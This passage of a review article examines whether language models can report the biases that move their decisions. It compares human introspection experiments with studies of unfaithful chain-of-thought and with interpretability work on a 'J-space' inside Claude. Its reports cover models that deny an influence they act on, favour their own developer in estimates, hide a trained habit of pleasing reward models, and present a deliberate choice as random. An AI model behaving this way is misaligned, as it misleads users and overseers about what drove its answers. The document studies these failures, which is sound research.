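| Apsel and Jones | Word sorting, 15 stereotypes and one set of neutral words | GPT-4.1 and o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | Off and on, or a step-by-step prompt for Llama |
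| Pearman and colleagues | Gender questions with too little information | Five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters | Direct answer and step-by-step prompt |
| Halimeh and colleagues | Choosing groceries in a browser | Six, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Off and high effort |
| Buchanan and Foster | Choosing portfolios | Twelve | None, with one-token answers only |

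Only Kraishan related bias to the number of reasoning tokens. His best evidence on length comes from Claude's answers, which averaged at most about 800 tokens per question. If a bias weakens only after much longer reasoning, that comparison would not have shown the change.

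## Does a model know what moved its answer?

A loan officer who realises that an applicant's choir membership has swayed them can correct for it. A bank's model could do the same only if something in its processing registered the influence, and its written reasoning rarely shows any sign of this. Psychologists have studied a similar failure in people since the 1970s, and their experiments suggested the comparison with models and the best way to test it.

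### Sincere explanations that are wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When they were asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

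In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs raised the rate of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide. When the experimenters suggested the word pairs as a cause, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. Even this agreement was unreliable, because for some words far more students reported an influence than the pairs could have influenced.

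Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging which causes are plausible, as an outsider would, rather than by observing what caused it. If so, people should also report influences that didn't exist, and they did. Students read a sad passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted much the same effect. On this account, a loan officer who says an applicant's debts decided the case may be right only because debts usually decide such cases.

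Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport causes in daily life. The interpretation of their results is also still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study rest on a mistaken view of what introspection is supposed to observe.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show that an individual person's stated reason for a choice was false. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 such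 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when later reports were included. When they missed the switch, they justified the choice with as much confidence and detail as their real ones. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, which can't have been the reason for their choice. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

To find out whether position matters, an experimenter has to move the stockings and see whether people's choices change, because asking them for their reasons isn't enough. Researchers who study models often skip this kind of test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought, and estimates that 21.7% depend on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model reached its answer.

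Unlike the shoppers, who explained their choices after making them, a model writes its chain of thought before its answer. The chain of thought can therefore help produce the answer, even if it leaves out something that influenced both.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models, like the shoppers, fail to mention what influenced their choices, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the letter pattern.

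Those models were not trained to reason at length, but Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models by putting an answer in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the inserted answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a more extreme result from earlier work, in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

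*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Barez and colleagues partly agree. They expect the text to describe only the factors that were important in causing the answer, not every internal calculation, and they note other researchers' warning that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. By this standard, if removing the choir line changes the loan decision, the choir was an important factor that the reasoning should mention, whatever else it describes correctly.

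### Searching for factors that nobody suspected

A hint test can find only an influence that the experimenter thought to plant, and a bank has no reason to plant a mention of a choir. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for candidate influences with a five-step method.

1. They sort the applications into ten groups of similar ones, take three from each group, and ask a language model which features might affect a decision. That model sees the 30 applications but none of the decisions.
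2. For each candidate feature, a language model writes paired applications that differ in that feature, and another model checks whether they differ in any other way. This check eliminated 42% of the candidates.
3. The model under test decides on the original applications. The researchers drop any feature that its reasoning cites as a factor more than 30% of the time, since the bias would not be hidden.
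4. The model then decides on both versions of 20 applications from each group, and the researchers double the number at each later stage. They apply the same 30% limit to the pairs in which the decision flipped.
5. They test whether more flips go one way than the other. They stop testing a feature early if the evidence is already strong, or if it has almost no chance of becoming significant.

The size of a bias is the difference between the two approval rates. Pairs in which the decision stays the same cancel out, so

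$$\Delta = \frac{D^{+} - D^{-}}{N}$$

where $D^{+}$ is the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version that emphasises the feature, $D^{-}$ is the number in which it approves only the other version, and $N$ is the total number of pairs. When Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from minority religions by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications, the surplus was about 92 approvals.

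Testing many features produces false alarms. If 20 features have no effect and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, one of them will pass on average. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of features, so each of 20 features would have to pass at 0.25%. They also require stronger evidence in the early stages, because repeated checking makes false alarms more likely.

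They tested seven models: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The table lists their findings, with the number of models in brackets.

| Task | Applications | Features that models favoured without citing them |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting candidates to interview | 1,336 | Being a woman (5), a Black-sounding name (5), speaking Spanish (1) |
| Approving loans | 2,500 | Being a woman (5), good English (3), a formal tone (2), minority ethnicity (2), minority religion (1) |
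| Admitting students | 1,500 | Minority race or ethnicity (4), being a woman (3) |

The biases ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and about a third are doubtful individually because their 95% confidence intervals include zero. The consistent direction is better evidence, since every gender bias favoured women and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority. Karvonen and Marks had already found biases in these directions by hand, using the same résumés. A bias's direction could still come partly from the applications, for example if women's names appeared with certain occupations more often than men's.

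The search can only find features that the first language model proposes. It would probably find the choir if several of the 30 sampled applications mentioned choirs, and miss it if none did.

The test also counts a model as citing a feature when the model mentions it only to deny its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' backgrounds, mentioning one race-related feature in 67.5% of its original responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok noted such details and called them irrelevant. A model that always denied being influenced could therefore pass the test while the influence continued.

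### Denying a bias while showing it

Planted hints have become less useful because newer models often ignore them. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for cases in which a model's own preferences affect its answers. In the main test, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that, under a bet with a friend, they will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain number and to a bad one otherwise. In half of the prompts, the causes are swapped.

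The researchers set the threshold at the model's median answer without the bet. A model that ignored the bet would therefore land on the good side about half the time, and they measured the bias as

$$b = 2\,(p - 0.5)$$

where $p$ is the share of estimates that lead to the good donation, averaged over both arrangements. Averaging also cancels any anchoring on the threshold itself. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that roughly 90% of their estimates landed on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%.

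In one example, models estimated the total number of giraffe spots, and an answer below 40 million would trigger the good donation. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the bet might manipulate its answer and that it should ignore it. It then estimated 54 million, 52.6 million, 48 million and 41 million, first by slightly lowering its figure for the giraffe population and then by lowering the number of spots per giraffe. It called 48 million its honest answer regardless of how the question was framed, but its final answer was 36 million. On the same question, Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, explicitly wrote that it should aim for a number that helped the good cause.

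No single estimate proves a bias, since the model might have answered 36 million anyway, so Betley and colleagues calculated how many biased responses there must have been to produce the surplus on the good side. They attributed the surplus first to responses that admitted the influence, then to those that mentioned a possible bias, then to those that didn't mention one, and only then attributed any remainder to those that denied it. Even with this generous method, they attributed a large share of the Claude models' bias to responses that denied it. For Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they attributed much of the bias to responses that admitted it.

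For most commercial models, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning. When they obtained the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, it acknowledged the influence even less often than the summaries did. Their results are not a ranking of models, because they developed most of the tests on Claude, and a model with a low score may have no preference about the outcome.

It's also uncertain whether the preference is moral. The bias was at or near its highest in a version without charities, in which the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked if the estimate fell on one side. The models may be trying to give the user a result they would like. When the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend chose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly than they had favoured the good cause.

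A more realistic test contained no obvious clue about the answer the user wanted. The user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said it had affected the estimate.

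Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could not see a pattern that emerged only across many people, but Claude's successive estimates are all in the same text, which the model processes again for each new token. Betley and colleagues conclude that the model either fails to notice what it is doing or notices and is dishonest about it, though their experiments don't show which.

### Training a bias into a loan model

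In the experiments so far, the researchers had to infer that the bias existed. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, created a bias deliberately. The researchers had Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, write its reasoning and then approve or reject loan applications. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, but didn't tell it the rule or reward any particular kind of reasoning.

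The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, its decisions followed nationality about 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, usually where it repeated the applicant's details. That share was almost the same before training. When two applicants differed only in nationality and both had expenses $1,090 above their income, the model described the deficit as a minor concern for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American.

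This supports the claim that models can learn hidden biases by repetition, as people did in the letter experiments, because the researchers know exactly which consistent pairing produced the bias. The study also suggests why the model's reasoning didn't mention nationality. Training strengthens what a model already does if it earns a reward, and this model hardly ever cited nationality as a reason before training, so there was almost nothing to strengthen.

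Loan officers are not supposed to consider nationality, so earlier training may also have discouraged the model from citing it. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with more acceptable criteria, such as education and occupation. The model still cited most of them infrequently. The exception was whether income exceeded expenses, which any loan officer would mention. This pattern resembles Nisbett and Wilson's proposal that people report causes that seem plausible, although the researchers who tested the model had trouble defining when a response uses a factor as a reason.

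They then tested whether the reasoning affected the decision. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning the same, and had the model decide again. If the decision came straight from the prompt, it should have flipped every time, but about 85% of the decisions stayed the same. So nationality mostly influenced the decision by slanting the reasoning.

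Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured how often bias appeared in both a model's reasoning and its answers. They gave five small open models questions about social groups and used a larger model to label the reasoning as biased or unbiased. Biased reasoning and biased answers tended to occur together, but the correlation was below 0.6 for every model and type of bias. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that, unlike people, models with biased decisions don't always have biased thoughts.

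Their measurements may understate the link. They counted all wrong answers as biased, including those caused by misreading the question, and such errors would lower the correlation. The contrast with people is also doubtful, because they didn't test any people and the stocking study shows that people can also give innocent reasons for a biased choice. Their other finding fits the trained loan model better. Adding biased reasoning to the prompt made the answers more biased, while adding unbiased reasoning from the same model generally made them less biased.

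### Three explanations of the silence

A model's reasoning might leave out the choir for any of three reasons. The model may never have represented the choir's influence in a form it could report. It may have had the influence in a reportable form but not mentioned it. Or it may have settled on the rating before it started reasoning, and then written a justification. The third explanation is compatible with either of the others because it concerns when the model settled on the rating, not what it could report.

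Some models clearly leave out things they could report. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user, and the models tended to choose the one they had rated more highly in a separate conversation. In some cases, the summary of the reasoning showed that the model was deliberately choosing its favourite, but the answer still presented the choice as random. Arcuschin and colleagues induced similar omissions by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and keep this out of its reasoning. Their search detected 85% of these biases. It can therefore find biases that a model deliberately leaves out, but its results cannot distinguish these from biases that a model is unable to report.

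Asking the model whether the choir mattered would help, but a "yes" could be a plausible guess, like the guesses of the students who overestimated the effect of the word pairs. A better test would use many applications for which the experimenter already knows, from the paired versions, whether the choir changed the rating. If the model said "yes" more often when the choir had changed the rating, it could probably report the influence. The experimenter should also ask a second model that has only read the applications. If the second model did equally well, the first might be reasoning from the application like any outsider, as Nisbett and Wilson believe people do.

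An experimenter can test whether the answer was fixed in advance by altering the reasoning, or by keeping the reasoning and changing the prompt. For the trained loan model, the 85% result rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the text has no effect on the decision. The model could still settle on approval early and then write reasoning that leads there. Barez and colleagues describe a case of this kind from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote down a cosine of 0.8, which would lead to 4. The researchers traced its internal components and found that it had worked backwards from the hint to get that value.

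The giraffe estimates fall in between. Claude Opus 4.7's estimates tended to move towards the good side of the threshold as it reasoned, so it can't have fixed the number at the start, though it may have been steering towards one side all along. Longer reasoning went with less bias in most of the models, but it may not have reduced the bias. Models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate was on the bad side, so the long responses may show less bias only because more of them started there.

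The hardest explanation to establish is that the model could not have reported the influence at all. A model that has not mentioned the choir under any questioning so far might still do so if asked differently. Barez and colleagues note that when a model takes an internal shortcut, as in the misdescribed addition, its text can be coherent throughout, so only examining the model's layers will reveal the shortcut. This examination can sometimes also show content that the model represents but never writes down, which is the evidence needed to tell whether the model left out the influence or was unable to report it.

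## Where inside a model would such a bias sit?

To tell whether a model left out an influence or was unable to report it, researchers need to know which parts of its internal activity it can put into words. Neuroscientists ask the same question about the brain, and researchers have used one of their answers, global workspace theory, to guide a search for this kind of activity inside Claude.

### One workspace, many readers

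Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, which work at the same time and largely independently. A person isn't aware of this work, but at any moment a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all the processors can access. Some of them produce speech, so a person can talk about whatever is in the workspace. They can also hold it in mind and combine it with other thoughts.

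Dehaene and Naccache, who developed a neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, hold that being conscious of something is simply having it enter this workspace. Critics object that this leaves out what an experience feels like. The comparison with hidden biases doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns only what a person or a model can report and reason with. Suppose a loan officer warms to an applicant because of the choir, but nothing about this reaction reaches the workspace. The officer will find the application sound and won't be able to say that the choir influenced that judgment.

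In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations in Claude that work like the contents of such a workspace. The model should be able to put these representations into words, call them up when told to, reason with them silently, and use the same one in many different tasks. Routine processing should run without them. The researchers first found representations the model could put into words, then tested whether they had the other properties.

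### Reading words from the middle layers

An activation is the list of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next for each token. A fixed matrix converts the final layer's activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, but activations from earlier layers have no obvious meaning. The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, interprets them by their effect on the model's output, either immediately or later in the text.

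A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here, it records how much each number at the last layer would change if someone slightly changed each number at an earlier layer. The lens uses an average of many such tables:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over these pairs of tokens in a thousand passages of text.

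The averaging separates words the model is generally ready to produce from words it happens to produce in one passage. Suppose that strengthening one pattern raises the score for "choir" by 3 points in one of 1,000 passages and has no effect in the rest. Its average effect is 0.003 points. A pattern that raises the score by 1 point in half the passages has an average effect of 0.5 points. The lens picks out patterns of this second kind.

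To read an activation, the researchers skip all the remaining layers and use the averaged table instead:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the scores, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its middle layers yield "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

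The researchers can also use the lens to change an activation. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called a J-lens vector, and they can replace one vector with another while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this one, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

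The J-space is the set of all activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can add up to. An activation's closest match in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, though the share differs by layer. The remainder lies outside the J-space.

Even if nine-tenths of the variance lies outside the J-space, the share of a model's biases outside it could be different, because variance measures how much activations vary, not what effect they have. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a small part of the activation largely controlled what the model reported. They told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a J-space part, typically 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59%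 of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in only 5%, and that effect fell to zero when the researchers also held the J-space fixed.

### Writing Spanish while reporting French

The clearest evidence that other processing bypasses the J-space comes from an experiment with Spanish passages that never name the language. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 different questions about a passage and replaced the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed each question.

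| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence is inserted) | Yes | Yes |

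Over eight passages, the model's reports and inferences followed the swap on almost every trial, but writing Spanish and noticing a French sentence were largely unaffected. The model must therefore have another representation of the language, outside the J-space, that is good enough for those two tasks.

"Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all the tasks, including those where swapping it made no difference, so finding a word there doesn't show that the model used it. Darley and Latané's bystanders similarly knew that other people were present but not that this had affected them. The bank's model might have "choir" in its J-space and be able to say that the applicant sings, while the choir raised the rating through a computation outside the J-space.

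A second experiment used the model's ability to break lines at a consistent width, which requires it to track how many characters it has written. Numbers were almost absent from the model's J-space while it continued a passage, but they appeared when the researchers asked how long the lines were. For one passage the model answered 46, and after a swap that turned counts in the forties into sixties, it answered 65. The swap also changed its answer from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of the count, but didn't move the line break when the model was only writing.

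So a model can use information outside its J-space and bring it in when a question requires it. The choir's influence might behave like the line count, absent from the J-space while the model rates the application but available if the bank asks about it. If so, its absence during the rating wouldn't show that the model can't report it.

### What the model can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing most of the J-space's content. At each token, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of layers, except any for words the model was about to output. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, using narrower and wider bands. Two of the tasks were versions of the same mathematics test, and the other twelve fell into two groups.

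| Almost unaffected, even by the widest deletion | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | Trivia questions without options |
| Finding an answer in a given text | Questions that need several steps |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Translating |
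| | Summarising |
| | Writing sonnets |

The deletion hurt the model's performance on the mathematics test much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think this is because the model doesn't have to hold a step in the J-space once it has written it down.

These groups match human automaticity only partly. Most people have to concentrate on an academic exam, even with multiple-choice answers, while a bilingual person may translate a simple sentence without effort. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that one could define automatic processing in a model as processing that doesn't need the J-space. But then automatic processing would bypass the J-space by definition, and the experiments would no longer be evidence that this processing resembles a person's habits.

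Rating an application from 0 to 10 looks more like judging whether a text is positive than like writing a sonnet. If rating works the same way as judging sentiment, the bank's model could produce nearly the same ratings with most of its J-space removed. This would be simple to test, but none of the fourteen tasks involved a decision about a person.

### How closely does this resemble the brain?

In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark. They see four main parallels with the workspace in the brain: the J-space holds what the model can report, its capacity is small, many other parts of the network read from and write to it, and deliberate reasoning depends on it while routine processing doesn't. They have a stake in the outcome because the theory is theirs, but they also list important differences.

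One difference between brains and language models is recurrence. In the brain, signals travel back and forth in loops, which can keep a thought active for as long as a person needs it. In a model's forward pass, signals travel through the layers in only one direction. Successive layers can still do some of what these loops do. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. The model can also continue a line of thought by writing tokens and reading them back, though each token carries far less information than the activation that produced it.

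The J-space also seemed too large to match human working memory. It had about 25 active J-lens vectors, while most estimates of working memory are three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the vectors described the same thing, and later tests with long lists of words support this. When the words were unrelated, the J-space at any point held only about six of the words the model had already read, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, the J-space soon held nearly the whole list, including animals the model hadn't reached yet, so it seems to have been representing the category.

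The third difference is how information enters the workspace. A person either becomes aware of a faint image or doesn't. If they do, activity surges across the brain after about a quarter of a second, and an image right at the threshold only sometimes triggers this surge. Dehaene and Naccache call this ignition, and their first draft noted that the evidence for it in Claude was missing. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input representations of two countries and placed the blend at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation varied with the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the layers, it was close to one country or the other.

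That is also roughly where readable words start to appear in the J-space. The sharp switch looks like ignition, but the researchers don't know whether contents compete to enter the workspace, as they are thought to in the brain. The model was somewhat worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind, as you would expect if the workspace is limited.

### Other commentaries and an open model

Anthropic published the commentary alongside two others by researchers who had no part in developing the theory, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations in the model can be reported and used in reasoning, and the four researchers find the evidence for this strong.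 A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream works like the workspace in the theory, connecting separate specialised modules. They consider the second claim unsettled and, on the third, note that Anthropic doesn't claim to have found such modules.

They also point out that the lens selects directions that strongly affect later words, so we should expect the J-space to be unusually influential even if its contents had little else in common. Because the lens works one token at a time, it will miss concepts that can't be expressed in a single token. If the model has a real workspace, the J-space only approximates it, so an influence that seems to lie outside the J-space might still be in the real workspace, where the model could report it.

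Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, tried to reproduce the findings with two colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The table summarises their results.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item before the model names it | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind when told to | Moderate success |
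| Tests with several languages and with typing errors | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Inconclusive, because swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planning a rhyme and calculating in several steps | Not replicated |

Nanda is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives imperfect access to it. He thinks the failures may be due to mistakes in his team's experiments or to Qwen being a weaker model. His team also found an example of how a limited vocabulary can hide information. When Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, the J-space contained Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". English tokens would have been too short to reveal this.

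The replication did not include the Spanish-to-French swap or the deletion experiments. The evidence for a division between reportable and routine processing, which matters most for hidden biases, therefore comes only from Anthropic's tests on its own models.

### Silent, but in a reportable form

None of these experiments involved a stereotype or an irrelevant number, but Gurnee and colleagues did examine a model with another kind of hidden bias. Other researchers had trained it to believe that the programs scoring a model's answers during training have certain quirks, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to cater to these quirks and conceal this from users. When the model was about to respond, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words from the lens, even when it had only been asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model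 without this training.

This model did not disclose something it represented in a reportable form, which is sense B without sense C. It is a poor guide to accidental biases, though, because its training included a description of the quirks. A model that picked up a preference for singers from patterns in text might never have learned a description that could show up in its J-space. Nanda adds that training a model on a narrow subject tends to make it represent that subject all the time, so the signal may be easier to find here than in ordinary models.

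A different experiment shows the same kind of omission without any special training. The researchers first found which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, for example better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of its answer so that it chose the other one. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the J-space immediately afterwards, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the outcome it had not preferred. The answer itself showed no sign of the conflict.

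### When a model doesn't register race

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared how models represent race before and after alignment, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow human values. In ambiguous contexts, such as when "black" could mean a colour or a group of people, alignment weakened the representation of race in the early layers. It also increased the kind of implicit bias that word-association tests measure. The proposed explanation is that when a model doesn't represent race, it doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding prejudice.

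This reverses the usual picture, in which a hidden bias begins with an automatic response to race and deliberation then corrects it. An experiment that Anthropic ran after discussions with Dehaene and Naccache makes the explanation more plausible. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either that country or a different one. Deleting "France" from the J-space in the earlier of the model's readable layers hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different country. The model apparently needed to represent something first in order to keep it out of its answer.

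The rise in implicit bias may have a less worrying explanation. If the aligned model treats "black" as a colour, it may pair the word with unpleasant ones because of phrases like "black mood", which would raise its score without any increase in racial prejudice. Apsel and Jones suggested a similar explanation for "dark" and "light". A test with names instead of colour words would help to distinguish colour associations from racial prejudice.

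A weak representation of race in the early layers doesn't show that the model couldn't report race's influence. In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing reportable or the lens can't read them. Race could also enter the J-space later, after the early layers have influenced the answer.

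Every token passes through the same number of layers, but researchers can still compare differences between layers with human response times. Jennifer Hu, Michael Lepori and Michael Franke compared how a model's answer develops from layer to layer with measures of how people process the same material over time. They found that the layer-by-layer pattern helped to predict the human measures beyond what the model's final output could predict. The same approach could test whether the choir's effect appears before or after the model has processed the applicant's debts. An early effect would resemble a fast first impression, but its timing would not show whether the model could report the effect.

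### What would show that a bias is out of reach?

*CogBias* (2026) comes closer to the biases discussed in earlier sections. It looks for directions in a model's activations that underlie cognitive biases and changes the activations along those directions. If researchers could weaken anchoring by suppressing a direction, they would know one place where they could control the bias, but they would still have to find out whether the direction lay inside or outside the J-space. They could use Gurnee and colleagues' method of splitting a representation in two to do this.

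For the bank's model, the researchers would start with paired applications in which mentioning the choir raises the rating. They would then swap the J-lens vector for "choir" with the vector for a hobby that doesn't affect ratings, such as chess. If the model's report now listed chess as the applicant's hobby but its rating still included the extra point, the report and the rating would depend on different representations, as they did in the Spanish experiment. Next, the researchers would hold the J-space fixed and remove the rest of the choir representation. If the extra point disappeared, it must have come from outside the J-space.

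They would also need to ask the model when the choir had mattered, because the line-counting experiment shows that a question can bring information into the J-space. The influence would count as unreportable only if the model's answers were then no more accurate than those of an outside model that had read the same applications. Even then, a better lens might reveal the influence in a part of the workspace that current methods miss.

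None of the research described here shows this for any bias. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it enough, the way well-practised tasks do, but they didn't test this. The small Qwen model that other researchers trained to approve Canadians and reject Americans would be a good first test, because its bias has a known cause. Building the lens would take little text, as Nanda's team needed only 25 short passages to build one for a larger Qwen model. But nationality mostly affected the small model's decisions by slanting its written reasoning, so researchers would have to test the individual sentences of that reasoning as well as the decision. They would also have to check that such a small model has a usable J-space.

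## Does the comparison import assumptions that hold only for people?

If researchers ran those tests and found a bias that a model really could not report, calling the bias automatic would still imply more than the tests had shown. In psychology, the word suggests that the processing is quick, that it saves effort, and that a person could correct its mistakes by thinking harder. Psychologists disagree about how far these features occur together even in people, and some of these features have no obvious counterpart in a model.

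### The dispute among psychologists

The idea of fast and slow thinking is widespread in psychology, economics and philosophy, and *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* calls its popularity hard to overestimate. In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that psychologists should stop dividing mental processes into two types. Bargh had himself drawn up the usual list of four features of automaticity, but he and Melnikoff objected to the assumption that these features occur together. An experienced driver, for instance, handles a car with little attention but still sets off intentionally. Their follow-up letter, *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), says that nobody has ever shown the features to be correlated.

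If they are right, someone who sees a model rate a loan application without any reasoning can't use the comparison with people to conclude that the rating will also be hard to correct or impossible to report.

Gordon Pennycook and four colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that leading theorists had already given up the idea that the features come as a package, and that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that separates the two types. Evans and Stanovich had set out such a theory in 2013. They define Type 1 processes as autonomous, meaning they run whenever their trigger appears and need hardly any working memory, and they tie Type 2 processing to working memory. Other features, such as speed and accuracy, often go with one type or the other but don't define it.

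Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature can't predict anything if it correlates with nothing. They also quoted passages in which the same theorists still described Type 1 processing as fast and undemanding. The quotations are awkward for those theorists, but the argument about prediction goes too far. Pennycook and colleagues said that the other features *need not* correlate with the defining one, which leaves room for correlations under particular conditions, and Evans and Stanovich do predict some.

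Belief bias is an example. In experiments from 1983 that Evans and Stanovich cite, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. When later experimenters put people under time pressure or made them hold something else in memory, logical accuracy fell and belief bias increased. If the extra burden had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more often, and guessing would have weakened the influence of belief too.

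Models show a hint of the same pattern. When ChatGPT-4 answered bat-and-ball questions without writing out any working, it made few errors, and most of them were the tempting answer.

### Automatic processing can be sophisticated

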